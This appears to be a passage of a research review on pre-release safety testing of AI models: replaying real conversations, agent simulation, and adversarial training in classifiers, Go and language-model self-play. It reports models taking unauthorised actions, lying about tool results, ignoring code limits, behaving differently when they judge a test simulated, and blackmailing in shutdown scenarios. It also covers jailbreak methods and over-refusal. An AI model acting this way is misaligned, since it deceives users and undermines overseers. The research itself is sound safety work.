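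Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on a real system, because this test can't distinguish a model that harms only simulated systems from one that convinces itself every system is simulated.

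A test can reach real systems even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AISI exercise in which the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and the model took unauthorised actions there. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

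Running tests without a live internet connection protects outsiders, but it may make realistic tests harder to build. The adversary has to write any web page the target visits, or the designers have to avoid tasks that need the web. If no test ever includes a working connection, a target could also identify real use by checking whether it can reach a live website. Stored copies of websites would make this clue less reliable, but only for the pages that someone had saved.

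## Using recorded conversations in place of invented scenarios

After a developer releases a model, people's conversations with it provide a large supply of realistic inputs. OpenAI tests each new model before release by having it answer messages that users sent to its predecessor. Nobody has to invent a scenario, and the mix of inputs roughly matches ordinary use.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

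Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Draw recent conversations at random, pick a user message in each, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
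4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The tests by Souly and colleagues also began with real sessions, but an adversary simulated each task from a summary. Deployment simulation instead keeps the real text and generates only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

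Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The sample excluded business accounts, file attachments and everything sent through OpenAI's API, so it would not include an invoice-paying agent built on the API. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and the others were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge.

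### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user messages selected because earlier models had answered them badly. These prompts cover only disallowed content.

The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted it in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of their six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

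Across 60 pairs of model and behaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are many times more common than others in every model, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

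Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict behaviour rates better than the previous model's rates did, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

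Williams and colleagues also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, so some of their forecasts date from after the release. They registered these before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The earlier forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative, while the new ones clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006). The team later corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, which narrowed the advantage (p = 0.047). Because this correction came after the outcomes were known, the team does not present the final result as confirmation.

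The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

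In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The worst error, a factor of 21, was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ continues conversations recorded with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the rate in real use. The error then splits into two factors:

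$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{choice of conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{simulated environment}}$$

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. The result is encouraging because developers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But the result comes from successive versions of one product, and the team warns against expecting the same after a large change in what a model can do.

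Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knows of in these releases. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run afterwards on simulated conversations, would have found it before release. Because this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, it is little evidence of how well the audit would detect others.

### Whether the model notices the replay

When asked to classify single transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment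 tests. On all three measures that Williams and colleagues used, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. When a new model is tested before release, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might notice that they don't read like its own. The classification test on ChatGPT conversations did not cover that case. GPT-5.4 voiced suspicion about as rarely when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations (2.7 times per 100,000 replies) as in real use (2.2 times), but stated suspicion gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test.

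### Replaying the work of an agent

Agents are harder to replay, because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside systems. Those systems have usually changed since the recording, and an unreleased model with access to the live ones could do the very damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

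- the original session, so that an identical command gets the same result as before, including any temporary failure
- the codebase as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A model compared the real and simulated final turns of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

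Win rates against strong models in the previous section were mostly far lower, but those adversaries had to invent whole scenarios, whereas here everything before the final turn was real. GPT-5.4 made the comparisons, and the newer GPT-5.5, which was the target, might have noticed more. The sessions also came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, and an office agent that works through email and a bank's website leaves no equivalent of a codebase to restore.

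OpenAI used this set-up before releasing GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

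The system card also reports how well the judge recognises misalignment that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI removed one known category at a time from the instructions and ran the judge again. The judge still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated level 3 and above, so a new kind of failure could occur in the simulation without any reviewer seeing it.

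OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again includes forecasts from replayed Codex sessions. For several behaviours, the judge relies on the target's written reasoning, for example to tell a fabricated fact from an honest mistake. The news site Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning is drastically harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If the judge can't tell what the target was doing, using real inputs doesn't help.

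### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only developers have such records of their own models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations. For the three models that Williams and colleagues analysed, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

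Forecasts were much worse for the behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outside researchers therefore have a usable substitute for ordinary chats, but not yet for the long tasks where the most serious failures would occur.

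### Sampling compared with searching

A random sample of recorded conversations can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that answers a billion messages a day would fail 5,000 times a day.

The threshold was higher for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues audited 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, found none, and conclude that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The earlier formula for clean test records, $m/(m+n+1)$, suits replays better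 than invented tests because replayed inputs resemble those in deployment, but even a million clean replies are little evidence that the next billion will be clean.

Statistical methods can lower the threshold when the rare event is the reply rather than the input. For example, a target may answer the same message terribly only once in a million times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies *importance sampling*, which draws replies from a distribution where harmful ones are more common, then gives those replies a smaller weight to correct for this. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* mixes the target with a less safe variant of itself. One objection is that the mixture mainly produces the variant's own kinds of failure, so if the target uses different insults from the variant, the estimate will miss them.

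When the input is rare, the developer can instead choose which recordings to replay. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a payment, and the target misbehaves in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. A random sample of 100,000 conversations will probably contain no failures. If half the sample comes from payment conversations, it will contain about five. The developer then weights each failure by 1/50, because payment conversations are 50 times as common in the sample as in real use, and this gives the correct estimate of about one in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work, and OpenAI has since described LASER, a tool that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. The developer still has to guess that the failures occur in payment conversations.

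No set of recordings can test how a target behaves in a situation that has never arisen. If the invoice-paying agent gains the ability to open bank accounts, the old sessions will contain no opportunity to misuse it. A target that misbehaves only after a certain date would also pass the test if the replayed conversations keep their original, earlier dates.

In one direct comparison, Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies to ordinary user messages from WildChat, and compared the ranking with one from Petri audits, where an adversary invents the conversations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday replies may reveal a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or that common faults such as excessive compliance may largely determine Petri's overall scores. They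 don't know which is right. In either case, a ranking of models doesn't provide the particular failures that adversarial training needs.

### Starting the adversary from a real conversation

A developer could combine the approaches by giving the adversary a recorded session to alter. Williams and colleagues did not test this, so its value has to be inferred from related results. The adversary might take a session in which the agent paid forty real invoices, change one bank confirmation to show a double payment, and let the target continue. Nearly everything the target reads would then be real. If each generated reply has the illustrative 2% chance of revealing the test, a scenario with 300 generated replies goes undetected 0.2% of the time, and one with ten goes undetected 82% of the time.

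Those figures are probably too optimistic, because each altered line has to be consistent with the real ones around it. In the audits by Kissane and colleagues, real surroundings also did little to disguise a suspicious task. A recorded opening should therefore help most with failures that arise in routine work, such as hiding a mistake, and least with dramatic opportunities for sabotage.

The adversary would also need a limit on how far it may depart from the record. *ASTPrompter* (2024) trains an adversary to favour likely prompts as well as successful ones, and reports a success rate 5.1 times higher with inputs 2.1 times more likely. It measures likelihood with a general language model. Replacing that model with one trained on recorded conversations would make the penalty for unlikely prompts better reflect the deployment distribution, though none of these studies tried it.

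Once inputs are altered or selected, their frequencies no longer show how often such inputs occur in ordinary use. The challenging prompts were also real messages, but they were a poor basis for forecasts because someone had chosen them for causing failures. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, found a similar effect when they compared two public benchmarks built from the same user prompts. After filtering, the prompts no longer tested several aspects of how a model deals with its user. This matters less for retraining, since a rare failure is worth correcting whatever its rate. But the developer would need a separate random sample, kept out of training, to check whether the retrained model does better in ordinary use.

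Recordings of agents' work are scarce outside the large developers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends collecting them in "shadow mode", in which an agent receives real inputs but the software around it blocks any action that would change the outside world. These recordings can serve as starting points for realistic tests. They would be most faithful up to the first blocked action, because someone has to invent what happens next, such as the bank's reply when the software stops the agent from paying an invoice.

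## What retraining on the failures changes

Finding a failure makes the target safer only if retraining also changes its behaviour on inputs that the adversary didn't find. In experiments on stories, the game of Go and chatbots, retraining stopped most of the attacks in the training data and usually made new ones harder to find. But at least one new search still succeeded against every retrained target.

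### From a failure to a new training set

Suppose an adversary discovers that the invoice-paying agent hides a double payment from a supervisor who has just complained about errors. The developer can retrain the agent on this failure in two ways. In supervised training, someone writes the reply the agent should have given, and the agent learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries several replies to the same message, and the judge's scores serve as the reward. No one has to write a correction, but the agent is also trained on any mistakes in the judge's scores.

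Either way, the developer mixes the failures with ordinary data so that the agent doesn't forget how to pay invoices. In the supervised case, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim B}\big[L(\theta,x,y^*)\big]$$

where $D$ is the ordinary data, $B$ the collection of failures found so far, $y^*$ the corrected answer, and $\lambda$ the share of training devoted to failures. No theory determines the best share. One Go program devoted 0.08% of its training games to adversarial positions, while *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending language model in turn, uses equal numbers of harmful and benign requests.

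The loop also needs a stopping rule. The obvious one, stopping when the adversary no longer succeeds, can end the loop too early, since an adversary can also fail because its own training has got stuck.

The second term of the objective depends only on the inputs in $B$, so the target can satisfy it with a very narrow change in behaviour. The agent might learn to admit double payments but still hide late ones. It might also learn to recognise the adversary's style, such as its frequent use of round sums, and be honest only when it sees that style. Unrealistic inputs can therefore both hide a failure during the search and then teach the target a rule that applies only to tests.

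Over-refusal is the opposite error. If every input in $B$ calls for a refusal, a target that refuses everything gets them all right. Ordinary data correct this only if they include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. *FORK* (2026), in which an attacker and a guard each build a library of skills, pairs every harmful objective with a benign one in the same simulated world with the same tools.

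Retraining can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a target trained to beat rock plays paper. The adversary then switches to scissors, the target to rock, the adversary to paper, and so on without end, even though each round of training defeats the latest attack. The usual remedy is to keep old failures in $B$, or old adversaries in the game. *FORK* keeps every earlier version of its players for this reason.

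### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tested the full adversarial training loop on a language task that Christiano had proposed. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that the new sentence described someone being injured. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another.

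The target classifier failed whenever it let an injury through. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also counted. No program could check this reliably, so people labelled the examples.

The adversaries were mostly people too. In the first round, contractors wrote stories on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a story once its score fell below 5%, if they still thought it contained an injury. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier failed to flag.

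For the third round, the researchers built a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements, ordered by how much they would lower the score. Another language model suggested the replacements so that they would fit the sentence.

The rounds added 1,492 handwritten examples, 12,514 paraphrases and 4,904 tool-assisted examples to the training data. Labellers found an injury in 46%, 21% and 62% of these, respectively. As in the image experiments, many apparent failures were therefore not failures, although they could still serve as training data with correct labels. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the adversary. Its stories lacked variety, and the mistakes it found were often harmless sentences that a classifier had rejected.

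To isolate the effect of the adversarial examples, the researchers removed one ordinary example for each adversarial one they added. This kept the training set at 166,210 examples, about 11% of them from the attacks. They then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure and how often the filter failed on ordinary stories.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
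|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a test on ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |

### How much the threshold contributed

Without a filter, 2.4% of the generated sentences contained an injury. A classifier with no adversarial training reduced this about 800-fold, to an estimated 0.0030%, at its own strict threshold. The final, adversarially trained filter reached an estimated 0.0022%, but the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from chance. The 95% intervals run from 0 to 7.0 injuries per 100,000 sentences before adversarial training and from 0 to 5.6 after it.

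The final system discarded any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that did not noticeably reduce story quality. In direct comparisons, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Such a cautious threshold is practical for a story generator because it can always write another sentence, but an agent that must answer a particular email often has no such alternative.

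Adversarial training didn't visibly help on ordinary stories at looser thresholds either, where there were more misses to compare. That isn't surprising, since the contractors' stories were quite unlike ordinary ones. The benefit appeared only under attack. The final classifier caught most of the stories that had fooled its predecessors, so the training had made progress. Stories that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests they exploited old weaknesses that the training had missed.

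Doubling the search time is real progress, but only modest evidence about the worst case. At three failures per 100,000 sentences, someone sampling at random would have to label about 33,000 sentences to find one failure, while a contractor with the tool still found one in under half an hour. However, the contractors could rewrite the final sentence as well as the story before it, so some of the failures they found may be valid but implausible, because the story generator would almost never write such a sentence.

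The team later called its original announcement too positive. It had hoped to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but the result fell well short. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the final classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

A follow-up analysis found that the classifier had learned very little from the tool-assisted stories. With the usual 50% cut-off instead of the strict threshold, it labelled more than 99% of those held out for validation as harmless, although most contained injuries. Training had presumably raised the stories' scores just enough for more of them to cross the strict threshold. The team also suspected that the classifier owed part of its measured gain to recognising the style of the attacks.

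The researchers' explanations concern both the method and how they ran the loop. They updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted stories, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. They also asked contractors for the lowest possible score, which encouraged borderline injuries instead of severe ones. They did not think they had shown adversarial training to be ineffective.

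The task also differed from the one Christiano had in mind. When a small classifier overlooks an implied injury, it has misunderstood the story, and a larger model might understand it better. The team recommended that later projects choose tasks where causing a catastrophe takes skill, so that a capable model can avoid one by not attempting it.

### Go, where every legal move is allowed

Go avoids two of the difficulties in the Redwood project. The rules determine who won, so there are no errors in judging the outcome. An opponent may play any legal move, so every position the adversary reaches is a valid input. If a defended program still loses, the training has missed some positions or failed to teach a general enough rule, and unrealistic inputs can't explain the loss.

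In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies while planning. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early by passing, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

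A second search found a different attack. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

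In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program. The adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining, and they built a new program on a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's type of neural network was to blame. The table shows the adversary's win rates in both studies and the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

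| Defence | Attacks already known | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% at 4,096 | – |
| Ring positions in training, until May 2023 | 0% at 32 | 47% at 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, until December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096, and 91% at 512 without a ring |
| Ring positions in training, until May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | a few per cent | 42% at 65,536, and 81% at 512 |
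| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The adversary then trained against the new version until it won most games or reached its compute limit. KataGo kept beating the earlier adversaries because its training data included games from all previous rounds.

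The problem was therefore narrow patches, not cycling. All nine adversaries captured rings, though the rings varied in size, position or the stones inside them. People find these variations no harder to defend against than the original. KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured. The digit classifier that Dunn and colleagues retrained behaved similarly, but KataGo was far more capable and its inputs were indisputably valid.

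The experiment also shows why developers shouldn't stop retraining just because an adversary fails. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather poorly against the versions they were trained to beat. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. A developer who stopped at the first of these failures, in round five, would have had a program that was still easy to exploit.

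Nine rounds of retraining made KataGo harder to exploit. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, where further training no longer helped. The original attack, by contrast, had quickly extended to deeper search. But the ninth adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing power spent on KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

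Over the nine rounds, the search for attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the retraining. Tseng and colleagues suggest that KataGo might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, which would require ways to find them with less computing power. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make an attack take too much computing power to find.

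Ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it this way. One member of the team then learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the attack against several programs. A valid input can therefore be almost unheard of in real use until somebody publishes it.

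### Training the adversary and the target together

The Go experiments trained the adversary and the target in turn, with a long round of training for each. Several groups working on language models instead update both throughout training, so that the adversary always attacks a recent version of the target. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles.

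The game starts with the model, as the attacker, rewriting a harmful request to look innocent or a benign one to look suspicious. The same model then answers the rewritten request as the target. It reasons privately before writing in either role. WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, checks whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.

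The target gains $h$ points for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ points for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses $r$ for answering a harmful request or refusing a benign one. The attacker receives the opposite score. Smaller rewards encourage both roles to follow the required format and the attacker to preserve the purpose of the original request.

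Even these rewards favour some over-refusal. Suppose the target thinks a request is harmful with probability $q$, and that answering a harmful request always does harm. Refusing then earns $h + r(2q-1)$ on average, and answering earns $(1-2q)(h+r)$. Refusing is better whenever

$$q > \frac{r}{h+2r}$$

which is one third if $h$ and $r$ are equal. The target therefore does best to refuse some requests that it considers more likely benign than harmful.

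Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the game, no prompt leads to an unsafe answer at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. An unsafe answer scores −1, and any safe answer, including a refusal, scores 0 or more. The target tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time, so the equilibrium score would have to be −1. But the target could then raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

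The proof assumes that the attacker can produce any prompt, and "unsafe" means whatever the judge marks as unsafe. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. KataGo is a reason for caution, because it learned by self-play and still lost to the ring attack, even though idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Shah's objection to Christiano still applies too, because confirming that training has reached an equilibrium would require knowing that no better attack exists.

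The method worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five open models in the study. Both training methods also included ordinary conversations, because self-play without them made the model's everyday answers worse.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
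| Harmful answers, HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, "Do Anything Now" attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Benign requests answered, though they look harmful | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The largest improvement was on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests also served as starting points in training, so this test was probably the most similar to the training. Self-play had no advantage on the "Do Anything Now" attacks, in which the user asks a model to play a character without rules.

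These tests use prewritten attacks, but attacks that adapt to the target are better evidence about the worst case. PAIR, which revises a prompt in response to the target's answers, succeeded 21.8% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 10.8% of the time after self-play. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%, a difference of five of the 50 harmful requests tested. It still succeeded against the smaller Qwen models 62% and 80% of the time. The self-play game lasted only one turn, and the improvement seems to have carried over only weakly to longer conversations.

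Over-refusal depended heavily on the method and the model. After self-play without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of the benign requests that look harmful, compared with 93.6% after self-play with private reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations instead of its input. Judged on safety scores alone, this model would have looked like the best defence, because it refused nearly every harmful request. But on another set of benign questions, the share it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

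### Whether the attacks stay varied

Self-play also seemed to keep the attacker from settling on a few attacks, a problem Perez and colleagues had run into. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target, 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once the target learns to resist one tactic, training pushes the attacker toward others.

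The new attacks were also less like ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the original model, was 24.7, compared with 8.6 for attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed target. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher perplexity as novelty, but it may also mean that the prompts had become less plausible. The researchers did not test whether such prompts would occur in real use.

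Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and target, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a target. They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the target's score, since the attacker could then win by making the target write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

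They therefore trained two separate models and rewarded the attacker only for making the target treat a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful. Their judge compares pairs of answers because language models do this more reliably than they score single answers. The resulting target resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used separate models and updated them in turn. They trained the attacker alone first so that the target wouldn't dominate the game, and mixed in benign requests so that the target wouldn't refuse everything. They also had to block ways of exploiting the judge. Changing languages was an easy way to evade it, for example, so they set the target's reward to zero when more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request were non-Latin.

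Their targets remained useful and became about as safe as those from competing methods, but the attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem. Training both sides together is therefore not enough to keep the attacks varied. The results could differ from those of Liu and colleagues because of the learning algorithm, the private reasoning or the use of one model for both roles.

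Even an attacker that produces varied attacks in these games covers only some of the failures Christiano wanted an adversary to find. It starts from a list of requests and learns to disguise them, so training does little to make it search for kinds of failure that nobody has listed. The targets fail by giving a user harmful content or refusing a harmless request, and none of them has a long task in which it could deceive its user or sabotage the work.

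## Whether training on invented dilemmas carries over to other situations

KataGo learned to defend against each ring of stones it met in training without learning that an opponent can capture any ring. An adversary searching for deception or sabotage can't find every case either, so retraining works only if the target model generalises from the failures the adversary found to the ones it missed. Anthropic studied this with models that had blackmailed people in invented scenarios. Training on close copies of the scenarios nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in them but did not improve results on a broader assessment. Training on quite different conversations reduced the misbehaviour about as much with far less data, and also improved results on the broader assessment.

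### The tests and their copies

The study builds on Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes experiments where models could protect themselves or their goals by causing harm. In the best-known experiment, a model that handles a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the engineer in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Anthropic published the code and asked other researchers to make the scenarios more realistic.

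*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used the blackmail scenario and two other honeypots, one testing for sabotage of research and the other for framing someone for a crime. For their main comparison, the researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data couldn't have included accounts of that scenario.

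They concluded that the cause was a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In situations outside that training, the model seemed to rely on what it had learned from web text, including stories about rogue AI. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train on more scenarios of the same kind, so Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands, each giving the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is being compared with a rival system, and staff emails suggest tampering with the rival.

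### Declining, and explaining why

The researchers collected responses to these scenarios and had a judge discard those in which the AI misbehaved. They then trained Sonnet 4 to imitate the rest, about 10,000 transcripts or 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Every transcript showed the AI behaving well in a situation very similar to the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

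Next they changed how they generated the responses, adding instructions to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to object to unjust rules without breaking them. They then deleted the instructions and trained the target on only the responses. The AI in these responses still declined, but it now explained why. In one transcript it pointed out that changing performance data would be falsification, then planned to challenge an unfair comparison through the proper channels. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the set to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

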